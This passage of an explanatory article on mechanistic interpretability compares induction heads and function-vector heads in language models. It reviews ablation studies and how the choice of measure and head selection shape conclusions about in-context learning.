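However, the large models differ from the small ones in more than size. In small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most of them form in the first half of the layers, so many later layers can transform their output. Models with more than 16 layers also develop a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend to the token that induction would predict, but they don't raise its probability as an induction head would. Olsson and colleagues leave open what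 these heads do.

### Why the score is the same at every size

The token-loss difference stays at about 0.4 nats in models from two layers to 40, which is strange because almost everything else about language models improves with size. Olsson and colleagues also compared the last position in the context, token 8,192, with various earlier positions. The difference in loss still varied only slightly between models, and for some choices of earlier position, loss fell slightly more in the small models.

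The explanation is the early advantage of large models, most of which appears in the first ten tokens. After that, the loss falls by a similar amount in models of all sizes. Some made-up losses, in nats, show how this produces a constant score:

| Position in the text | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Token 10 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Token 50 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Token 500 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

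The difference in loss between token 50 and token 500 is 0.4 nats for both models. But from token 1 to token 500, loss falls by 4.1 nats in the small model and 5.1 in the large one. The large model's extra improvement of 1 nat comes entirely before token 50, so it lowers the loss at both token 50 and token 500 and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

This early gain is in-context learning by the 2022 paper's definition. Induction heads probably contribute little to it, because few tokens recur within the first ten and a literal induction head therefore has little to match. The loss during training also suggests this. Before the phase change, when there are no induction heads, the loss already falls until around token 50 of the context and then largely stops improving. After the phase change, it also falls beyond that point.

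A measure that starts at token 50 therefore isolates the part of the curve that the phase change adds. It detects the phase change well but is poor for estimating how much of all in-context learning forms during it. The figure of over 75% is a share of the improvement after token 50, and the share would be much smaller if we counted from the first token.

There is a reasonable case for leaving out the early tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models may do better there partly because they have more knowledge about the world and depend less on the context. A model that is better at continuing any short phrase would gain its advantage within a few tokens and keep it, without having learned anything particular from the text. Many people wouldn't call that in-context learning. But a large model might also use the first few words to identify the type of document, or even the particular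 book, which is closer to what people usually mean by the term. Average losses at each position can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The constant score is consistent with small and large models using the same mechanism after token 50, and Olsson and colleagues use it as part of their argument from continuity between sizes. But they also point out that 0.4 nats is probably harder to gain when the starting loss is lower, so a large model may need additional mechanisms to achieve the same figure. And because the score is the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, it doesn't show what the larger model does with its context that the smaller one doesn't, even if the mechanism behind that difference is large.

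## What are function-vector heads, and how do they differ from induction heads?

A few-shot prompt often asks for an answer that appears nowhere in it. If the examples pair France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, and the last line asks about Italy, the model can't get "Rome" by copying. In 2023 two groups independently found that large models condense such examples into a single vector, which can make a model perform the task with no examples in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li et al., 2023) traced this "function vector" to a small set of attention heads, now called function-vector heads (FV heads). *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) instead used the model's whole internal state at one position.

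### A task in one vector

Hendel and colleagues used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right continuation is "Yellow". They wanted to know whether the model has already extracted what it needs from the examples by some middle layer, so they ran it twice:

- In the first run, the prompt contained the examples and a dummy query, such as "Plum". They saved the vector at the final arrow partway through the layers.
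- In the second run, the prompt was only "Corn →". At the same layer, they replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one.

The saved vector has to supply the task because the second prompt has no examples, and the later layers have to get the query from the position of "Corn" because the first prompt didn't contain that word. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy, compared with only 10–20% without the saved vector.

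Hendel and colleagues also left the examples in place and inserted a vector for a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from examples of "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers mostly didn't recover the original task from the examples, even though they still had access to them.

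All these tasks had one-token answers, and the experiments don't show how the model builds or uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes both as poorly understood, and conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples.

### How to find the heads

Todd and colleagues began with a similar test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They averaged its internal state at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average to the state at layer 12 on prompts with no examples. GPT-J then gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time.

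The internal state mixes the outputs of many components, so the next step was to find out which ones carry the task. Todd and colleagues considered only attention heads, because these move information from the examples to the last token. Their procedure scores one head at a time:

1. Run the model on 100 prompts for a task, each with ten solved examples and a query. Average the head's output at the last token. What is specific to individual examples should mostly average out, leaving what the prompts have in common.
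2. Make new prompts in which the answers are in random order, so "hot" might go with "small" and "big" with "cold". The examples no longer show a consistent relation.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace this head's output with its average from the first step.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

The result is the FV score:

FV score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

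Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 on a shuffled prompt, and 0.35 when we replace the head's output with its average output. The head's score on this prompt is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. Its overall score is the average of these scores over many prompts and tasks. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 18 abstractive tasks, in which the answer doesn't appear in the prompt.

A shuffled prompt for the capitals task still lists capital cities, so a head that only made capitals in general more likely would add little. The heads with high scores should therefore mostly be those that carry the relation between question and answer.

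Real scores are much lower than 0.25. The highest is about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 2. No head restores the task alone, so Todd and colleagues combined the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads. For most tasks, adding more heads helped little.

### From heads to a function vector

The function vector for a task is the sum of the top heads' average outputs on that task:

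function vector = Σ (average output of head), summed over the top heads

Todd and colleagues add the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. With the antonym vector added, GPT-J gave the correct opposite for 48.2% of words when the prompt contained no examples.

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues 'The word "limitless", means' with "without limits". With the antonym vector added, it continues with "finite". Over many words, the vector raised the share of such sentences that GPT-J completed with an antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

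The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French.

| Model and prompt | Without function vector | With function vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on finding synonyms or judging whether a film review was positive.

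Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector triggers a computation in later layers and doesn't contain the answer itself. Antonyms provide a neat argument for this. Suppose that adding a fixed vector *a* to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small". The same step would have to lead back from "small" to "big":

big + *a* = small and small + *a* = big, so 2*a* = 0

If adding the same vector *a* turned a word into its antonym and the antonym back into the word, *a* would have to be zero and the two words would be identical. The model must therefore compute the antonym from the word and the function vector together. Consistent with this, the function vector has almost no effect when added in the last layers, where little computation remains. A vector that directly raised the answer's logit should still work there.

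For some tasks, however, part of a function vector's effect is simply to make certain words more likely. Converted directly into token probabilities, the capitals vector gives high probability to words such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that matched the original only in its 100 most probable tokens. With these substitutes, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals. The capitals vector therefore seems to work largely by making capital cities more likely in general, and the model presumably already associates each country with its capital.

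### The two kinds of head on one prompt

In the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", a literal induction head at the final colon attends to the tokens that followed the two earlier colons and raises the logits of "Paris" and "Tokyo", which are both wrong. A head that matches on the last two tokens finds no earlier "Italy:" and has almost no effect. It would help only if the prompt had already contained "Italy: Rome".

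FV heads also tend to attend to "Paris" and "Tokyo" here. In GPT-J, the ten heads with the highest FV scores attended most strongly to the example answers. But their combined output makes the model give the capital of whatever country comes last, and later layers can produce "Rome" from what the model learned in training.

The difference is clearer when the prompt contains no examples. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese. With the capitals vector added, its continuation mentioned Amsterdam. For prompts of this form, adding the vector raised the share of continuations that named the capital from 7.4% to 72.4%. An induction head would have nothing to copy here, because the prompt contains neither the capital nor any repeated text.

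Some heads are both function-vector (FV) heads and induction heads, but the two groups differ. Both kinds can attend to the same tokens in a few-shot prompt, so attention patterns there can't distinguish them. Todd and colleagues therefore measured prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens. Three of GPT-J's top ten FV heads scored fairly high, at 0.31, 0.49 and 0.56, but several others scored low. Some heads with high prefix-matching scores had low FV scores.

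Induction heads are also defined by how they attend and copy on text with no task in it. The FV score measures only whether a head's output helps with demonstrated tasks, however the head produces it. It would therefore be surprising if FV heads didn't matter for few-shot accuracy.

### Overlap across 12 models

Yin and Steinhardt computed both scores for every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They classified the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by FV score as FV heads. Induction heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, and FV heads were slightly deeper. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that FV heads may be deeper because their computation is more abstract, but they call this speculative.

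In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, 5–15% of the top heads were shared. This shows that the two groups are mostly separate, although the seven zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Four of the models have 144 heads or fewer, so their top 2% is at most three heads. One shared head would be an overlap of at least a third, so these four models must be among the seven with none. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, and an overlap of 5–15% is one to three heads.

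However, the two scores are related. In most models, FV heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads are at a similar level for FV score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place, outside the top 20. A head at that rank may still have a low score, because most heads score low on both measures.

Because of this correlation, Yin and Steinhardt ran some of their ablations with exclusion, sparing heads in the top 2% of the other kind.

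### The low scores in Llama 2

FV scores don't rise steadily with model size. Yin and Steinhardt found very low scores in their smallest model, Pythia 70M, and in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They suggest that Pythia 70M may be too small for FV heads to form. They suggest that Llama 2's architecture may explain its low scores, but they didn't test this.

Neither the number of heads nor their width explains the gap between Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The two models have the same number of heads, so Llama 2 7B isn't spreading the work across more of them. Their heads are also equally wide. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that wide heads carry stronger function vectors, because the highest scores were in two mid-sized Pythia models with unusually wide heads.

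Todd and colleagues saw a much smaller difference when they measured the same Llama model. Its top head scored about 0.047, slightly below the 0.053 in GPT-J, a model Yin and Steinhardt didn't include. The choice of tasks may explain some of this discrepancy, because Todd and colleagues averaged only over abstractive tasks that the model could do.

Low scores for individual heads also don't mean that Llama 2 lacks function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt summed the top heads' outputs and added the sum to shuffled prompts, most models regained most of their normal few-shot accuracy. The only exception they report is Pythia 2.8B. In Llama 2, the task information may be spread more evenly over many heads, so that each head has a small effect alone even if the heads matter a great deal together.

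### Function vectors and prompt format

Function vectors worked across many prompt layouts in the 2023 experiments. With 20 other templates, adding the vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy on prompts without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. But these templates mainly changed labels and separators, and the model had to generate a free-form answer in all of them.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested a bigger change to the prompts. They extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and cause-and-effect, from free-answer prompts in English, free-answer prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They used four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

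Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Function vectors for the same relation had a similarity near 0 when one came from free-answer prompts and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of prompt averaged 0.90. Much of what the vectors contain is therefore the prompt's format, so they represent something like "antonyms in multiple-choice format".

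One test used a prompt with a few antonym pairs, then a few translations into French, then the word "salty". Without a vector added, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation. The antonym vector from English free-answer prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts instead shifted probability towards the beginnings of French words for "sweet" and "soft", and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

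Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs are similar whenever the relation is the same, regardless of format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In the same example, antonym concept vectors from all three formats raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points. In each model, the 20 highest-ranked heads of this kind and the 20 highest-ranked function-vector heads had at most four in common.

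The evidence suggests that these more abstract heads are not the main source of few-shot ability. Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they could strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not introduce one. When head outputs from one format were inserted into prompts in another, the FV heads were still the ones that made the correct answer more likely. Their outputs must therefore have something useful in common across formats, even though the outputs' overall directions are nearly unrelated.

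### Heads that oppose the correct answer

Some heads that respond to the examples make the correct answer less likely. Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters in the preprint *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*. Each prompt showed four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as A if the sum is above 7. The model had to label a fifth pair.

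Wang selected heads whose output affected the choice between A and B, partly based on their sensitivity to the labels in the examples, and then tested each head's effect when the rule changed. Across three models and two families of rules, Wang counted 54 "writers", which support the correct label, and 27 "cancellers", which suppress it. Some heads were counted twice, once for each family.

Setting the cancellers' output to zero improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The largest gain raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%, on a task where guessing would give about 50%. These models could barely do the task, so stronger models may behave differently. The result depends somewhat on the method. When Wang replaced the cancellers' output with its average, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 7.4.

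Opposing heads can hide each other's effects. In the 410-million-parameter model, removing the writers for one rule family lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups together barely changed it.

The roles also depend on the task. One group of heads suppressed the correct label on a number rule but supported the correct answer on antonym prompts. An FV score averaged over many tasks would obscure this change, because a head that helps with one task and hurts another can score near zero.

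Wang didn't select heads by the FV score, and the labels A and B usually appear in the prompt, unlike the answers to abstractive tasks. Todd and colleagues ranked heads starting from the largest positive effects, so they left out any head that lowers the probability of the correct answer on average. The cancellers may therefore have little overlap with the heads they identified.

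## What happens to in-context learning when each kind of head is removed?

Olsson and colleagues didn't ablate any heads in their large models, so they couldn't measure what those models lose without induction heads. Other researchers have since done so in open models with up to 20 billion parameters. The first results seemed to confirm that few-shot learning depends on induction heads. But when Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and FV heads separately, they found that few-shot accuracy depended mostly on the FV heads, while the token-loss difference depended more on the induction heads.

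### Pruning a 66-billion-parameter model

The earliest evidence from a very large model came in 2022. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, by Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, examined OPT-66B, an open counterpart to GPT-3 with 4,608 heads (72 in each of 64 layers). They studied how many of these heads the model needs for 14 language tasks, such as question answering and commonsense reasoning, when the prompt contains zero, one or five examples.

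Ablating 4,608 heads one at a time on every task would have taken too much computing, so they estimated each head's importance from gradients:

importance = average of |(head's output) · (gradient of the loss with respect to that output)|

The product approximates how much the loss would change if the head's output were set to zero. The researchers then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads had been removed.

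Separately, they measured how much of the model's total prefix-matching score remained as they removed unimportant heads. Most of it remained after they removed the first 20% of heads, and it fell steeply only after 40%. So the heads the tasks didn't need tended to have low scores. Scores were also generally higher among heads that mattered for few-shot prompts than among heads that mattered for prompts without examples.

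Yin and Steinhardt cite Bansal and colleagues' work as evidence that removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues never removed the induction heads as a group. They removed unimportant heads and found most of the induction heads among the remaining 30%, or about 1,380 heads. We would expect a group that large to include most kinds of useful head. The importance score also doesn't specifically identify heads that help the model use examples. The head rankings for zero and five examples had an average correlation of 0.37, almost as high as the 0.41 between one and five examples.

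### Removing the strongest induction heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. That is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and about 23 or 69 of the 2,304 heads in InternLM2-20B.

To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over 500 samples of ordinary text. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers. If three of the induction heads were in layer 24, for example, the control ablated three random heads from that layer. This rules out the possibility that the induction heads look important only because they are in important layers.

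The first set of tasks used patterns that a model is unlikely to have learned in training. In the repetition task, the label is "Foo" if four letters repeat a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. The recursion task uses patterns like V D D D, and the centre-embedding task uses patterns like X B V B X. In another task, a fruit paired with an animal gets one label, and a piece of furniture paired with a profession gets the other. Without examples, the models were close to chance on all of these tasks, so nearly all accuracy above chance comes from the prompt. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama-3-8B with 10 examples in the prompt (20 for the task with four labels).

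| Task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

The paper's headline loss of up to about 32% is the drop of 31.6 percentage points in accuracy on repetition after removing only about ten heads. With 3% of heads removed, accuracy on the three letter tasks was near the 50% expected from guessing. InternLM2-20B lost less accuracy in most cases. Its accuracy on repetition fell from 88.1% to 73.4% with 1% of heads removed and hardly further with 3%, but its accuracy on word pairs with four labels fell from 77.3% to 41.3%.

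Crosbie and Shutova also used seven standard language tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive and whether a sentence is subjective. On these, they measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. For example, if a model scored 60% without examples and 80% with them, the benefit would be 20 points, and a 64% reduction would leave about 7 points.

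On the subjectivity task, ablating 1% of Llama's heads reduced the benefit of in-context examples by 63.8% when these were induction heads and by 11.8% when they were chosen at random. On film reviews, ablating induction heads reduced the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. Hate speech detection in Llama was an exception to this pattern, and both models failed to benefit from examples on some tasks even before ablation.

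A further experiment on the pattern tasks left the heads in place but blocked their attention to the tokens that induction would pick out, such as the labels after earlier colons. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this attention in 1% of heads lowered accuracy on repetition by 26.0 points, compared with 31.6 points for fully ablating them. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the attention usually hurt performance slightly more than removing the heads. The heads' contribution therefore depends on attending to those tokens.

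That is good evidence that some heads with high prefix-matching scores matter for few-shot learning, but it doesn't show how they use the labels they attend to. The strongest FV heads in GPT-J also attended mostly to example answers. If a few of Llama's top ten induction heads were FV heads too, blocking their attention to the labels would have disabled both functions. Crosbie and Shutova didn't compute FV scores. They also point out that removing one mechanism can't show whether it is the only one that matters.

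### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt ran their ablations on seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They ranked the heads by induction score or by FV score and ablated the top 1% to 20%. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, that is about 10 to 205 heads. They ablated each head by replacing its output with its average over their task prompts, and the results held when they used zeros or the output of another random head instead.

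To keep the choice of heads separate from the test, they randomly split the 37 tasks of Todd and colleagues, using 26 to compute the FV scores for the ablations and 11 to measure accuracy. They added eight new tasks to the evaluation set, four of them variations on existing tasks and four about tracking which property belongs to which thing. The resulting 19 evaluation tasks each had 100 prompts of ten examples and a query.

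The first round of experiments simply removed the top heads of each kind. Removing FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. The effects of removing FV heads and induction heads converged as more heads were removed.

The correlation between the two scores can explain this convergence. In a model with 1,024 heads, ablating the top 10% by induction score removes about 102 heads, probably including many of the 20 strongest FV heads.

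In the second round, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by FV score and took the next one instead. When they removed FV heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by induction score. For example, a 10% ablation of induction heads in Pythia 6.9B removed the 102 heads with the highest induction scores that were not among the top 20 by FV score.

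Removing induction heads while protecting the FV heads had little effect on few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while protecting the induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, removing either kind had a similar effect. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that most of the loss of accuracy in the first round came from removing heads that are both induction heads and FV heads.

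In seven of the 12 models, no head is in the top 2% on both scores, so ablating up to 2% of heads removes the same ones with or without exclusion. The two rounds can differ only when more heads are removed, so the extra damage in those seven models comes from removing somewhat weaker induction heads rather than the strongest ones.

The trend with size is harder to interpret than the comparison within each model. Pythia 70M has only 48 heads, so its "top 2%" is a single head, and Pythia 1B has fewer heads (128) than Pythia 160M (144). Accuracy also can't fall as far in a model with low few-shot accuracy, so the gap would probably widen somewhat with size even if the relative importance of the heads stayed the same. But this doesn't explain why the effect of removing induction heads falls to the level of removing random heads, because a more accurate model could also lose more accuracy when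 induction heads are removed.

### The opposite result on token loss

The order was reversed for the token-loss difference, which Yin and Steinhardt measured on 10,000 passages. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads with exclusion reduced this difference more than removing FV heads did, but the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads.

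Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from that of earlier work mainly because of the choice of measure. The reversal only shows how the two kinds of head rank. It doesn't show that induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference in these models, so it doesn't confirm the 2022 hypothesis. The shrinking margin also suggests that the hypothesis is less likely to hold in larger models.

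*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) reports the same split in three models of about 3 billion parameters, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. Another was "depth-grown". It started with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly copied a block of four layers during training until it also had 36. The third was "looped", meaning it runs the same block of eight layers twice on each pass.

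In all three models, removing FV heads lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference, lowering it more. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. Copying layers also copies their heads, and 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads in the grown model descend from two heads that were already strong before the first copying step.

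They trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the contrast between the three designs. Still, the contrast shows that the balance between the two kinds of head depends on how a model is built and not only on its size. The basic split is better supported, because it appeared in all three models and in those of Yin and Steinhardt.

### What the subtraction hides

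Kapl and colleagues also measured how much the loss rose at each position in the text, up to token 4,096, after removing 9% of the heads. Apart from the first few tokens, removing FV heads did more harm early in the text, but that harm then mostly levelled off. The harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position, and in the grown and looped models it eventually became larger than the harm from removing FV heads. In the ordinary model, removing FV heads did more harm at later tokens too.

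This looks inconsistent with the finding that induction heads matter more for the token-loss difference in that same ordinary model. The subtraction explains it. Some made-up numbers, in nats, show how:

| Heads removed | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise in loss at token 500 | Fall in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FV heads | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

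Here, removing the FV heads hurts the model more at *both* positions than removing the induction heads does. But nearly all of that damage is already present at token 50, so it cancels out, and the measure shows five times as much damage from removing the induction heads.

The result on token loss therefore means only that induction heads contribute more than FV heads to the improvement between an early and a late position, not that the model relies on them more when it predicts late tokens. It makes sense that induction heads contribute more at later positions, because the current token is more likely to have occurred before in a longer text. The harm from removing FV heads at early positions is harder to interpret. These heads may already be extracting something useful from the first few dozen tokens, or they may help predict ordinary text in ways that have little to do with context.

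### A few-shot task that requires copying

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested whether models recall items in the order they appeared. They used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma), each in both a base version and one trained to follow instructions.

In their first experiment, the prompt was 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the middle word. They measured the probability that each model gave to each of the other words coming next, averaged over 5,000 random orders. As induction predicts, several models favoured the word that had followed the repeated word the first time, but Llama hardly did.

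Removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores greatly reduced this preference where it existed. In the base version of Gemma, the probability of the following word fell from 7.1% to 0.2%. In the instruction-trained version of Mistral, it was 4.3% with one induction head removed and 1.4% with 100 removed, but removing 100 random heads instead raised it to 6.9%. Removing random heads increased the preference in every model except base Gemma, where the probability fell to 0.5%. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads normally reduce this kind of recall.

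The second experiment used a few-shot task. The prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the last list. After each letter, the instruction-trained Llama produced the correct next one with a probability of 0.98. This fell to 0.28 without its top 50 induction heads, but only to 0.90 without 50 random heads. For the instruction-trained Qwen, the probability was 0.97 with all heads intact, 0.00 without the induction heads and 1.00 without the random ones. Removing 100 random heads did about as much damage as removing the top 100 induction heads in both models, so the contrast holds only for moderate numbers of heads.

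The experiment did not include a comparison with FV heads, and some of the 50 ablated heads may also have been FV heads. But a function vector alone can't solve this task. It could carry the instruction to copy a list, but the next letter has to come from the list itself. Few-shot performance on this task should therefore depend on induction heads, and apparently it does.

Two details make the exact figures less trustworthy. Bajaj and colleagues report that the average head in the base Llama-3.1-8B had an induction score of 0.34, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, a close relative, scored 0.3 or higher, so the two groups may not have picked out the same kind of head. For the base models in all four families, Bajaj and colleagues also list the same probabilities after removing 200 random heads as after removing 300,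 which is unlikely if these were different ablations.

### Do the tasks decide the result?

The copying experiment suggests another way to reconcile the results of Crosbie and Shutova with those of Yin and Steinhardt. In the pattern tasks, the right label is always in the prompt, and the model has to find an example that matches the query and reuse its label. By contrast, Yin and Steinhardt class 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive, meaning that the answer is not in the prompt. By the same classification, only three of the 19 tasks that Kapl and colleagues used for evaluation are extractive, with the answer in the prompt: choosing the first of five items, picking out the animal in a list and finding the name of an organisation in a sentence.

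Yin and Steinhardt plot the tasks separately but base their conclusions on an average over mostly abstractive tasks, where literal copying rarely helps. If induction heads matter for extractive tasks and FV heads for abstractive ones, the average will favour FV heads because of the mix of tasks.

Their own explanation is that earlier ablations removed FV heads along with the induction heads. Both explanations could be partly right. Repeating the letter and word-pair tasks with the top FV heads excluded from ablation would help separate them. If accuracy still collapsed, the tasks would be the reason, and if it stayed high, the reason would be the overlap between FV heads and induction heads.

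### Did the selection favour FV heads?

The comparison is uneven because researchers pick FV heads for their effect on few-shot answers and induction heads only for where they attend on random tokens.

Causal selection can strongly affect the results of ablation. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), the prompt contained 16 sums whose answers were all one too high, and the model applied this rule with 86% accuracy. The researchers traced the behaviour to six heads by testing how information flows through the model. With these six ablated, accuracy on the altered task fell to 0% because the model gave the ordinary correct sum every time. Ablating six random heads had very little effect. Since the six heads were selected for producing the behaviour, we should expect it to disappear when they are removed.

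Yin and Steinhardt held out the evaluation tasks when they computed FV scores, which answers one version of this objection. The FV heads can't owe their advantage to a good fit with those tasks, so they must do something that carries over between tasks, such as from antonyms to capital cities. However, the evaluation tasks use the same general format, with ten solved examples and a query. Opiełka and colleagues found that much of a function vector is specific to the prompt's format, so the results are evidence of transfer to new tasks more than to new kinds of prompt.

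Testing on held-out tasks doesn't remove the asymmetry, because FV heads are still selected for helping with few-shot tasks in general. The damage from removing FV heads is therefore less informative than the result for induction heads, which are selected by their attention on random tokens. That attention doesn't directly measure few-shot performance, so the popular reading of the 2022 hypothesis made a testable prediction that removing induction heads would do more damage than removing random heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random ones once the top FV heads were protected.

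Selecting heads by attention alone may also make the induction group look weaker than it is. Wang notes that a head's contribution from a position depends on the value vector there as well as on the attention weight. Yin and Steinhardt's induction score can't distinguish ordinary induction heads from heads with negative copying scores, like those Olsson and colleagues found in their larger models. If the ablated group contains both, their effects could partly cancel.

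Crosbie and Shutova also used only the prefix-matching score, as did *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025). Both argue that so many heads can copy that a copying score doesn't single out induction heads. Leaving out the copying score is a reasonable way to avoid false positives, but their argument doesn't justify ignoring a strongly negative copying score.

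A fairer comparison would choose both groups of heads by causal effect and then test them on few-shot tasks. Causal effect could be measured, for instance, by checking which heads restore the right prediction on repeated random text.

### The heads that do both

Excluding strong FV heads from the induction group keeps their effects from being attributed to it. But a high FV score means that a head helps with few-shot tasks, so exclusion also removes the induction heads most likely to matter for those tasks. On an uncharitable reading, the result is circular, because the experiment tests only induction heads already selected for having no effect on few-shot answers.

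That goes too far, because the FV score doesn't detect every way a head can help. It uses the head's average output over many prompts for a task. If a head copies a different letter or name each time, the average keeps very little of what it copied, so the head can get a low FV score even if the model depends on it for the answer. Such heads aren't excluded from the ablation, so removing them could have lowered accuracy a lot. In models above 1 billion parameters it didn't, at least on this set of tasks.

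Removing FV heads that are not strong induction heads still impairs in-context learning a lot. Induction heads, by contrast, apparently matter much for the average few-shot task only if they are also good FV heads.

It is still unclear how heads with both induction and FV behaviour produce their effect. Ablation removes a whole head, so it can't separate two functions within the same head. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the effect of these heads to their FV behaviour, which is plausible given the results for heads with only one of the two behaviours. But some of them could be useful because they match patterns in the examples and pass on the result as part of a function vector.

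### What the random controls establish

Removing a fifth of a model's heads is likely to hurt it whatever those heads do. The random control measures this general damage. Yin and Steinhardt needed it to conclude that the loss from removing induction heads is mostly general damage, and Crosbie and Shutova needed it to rule out general damage as the cause of their much larger losses.

But the random control in the exclusion experiments isn't quite a fair comparison. As Yin and Steinhardt describe it, they sample the random heads from the whole model, without protecting the top FV heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, ablating 10% at random removes about two of the top 20 FV heads on average, and ablating 20% removes about four, while ablating induction heads with exclusion removes none. If the two ablations still do equal damage, removing induction heads must do somewhat more harm than removing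 random heads while sparing the same FV heads. So induction heads probably make a small contribution above the random baseline. A random control with the same exclusion would measure it.

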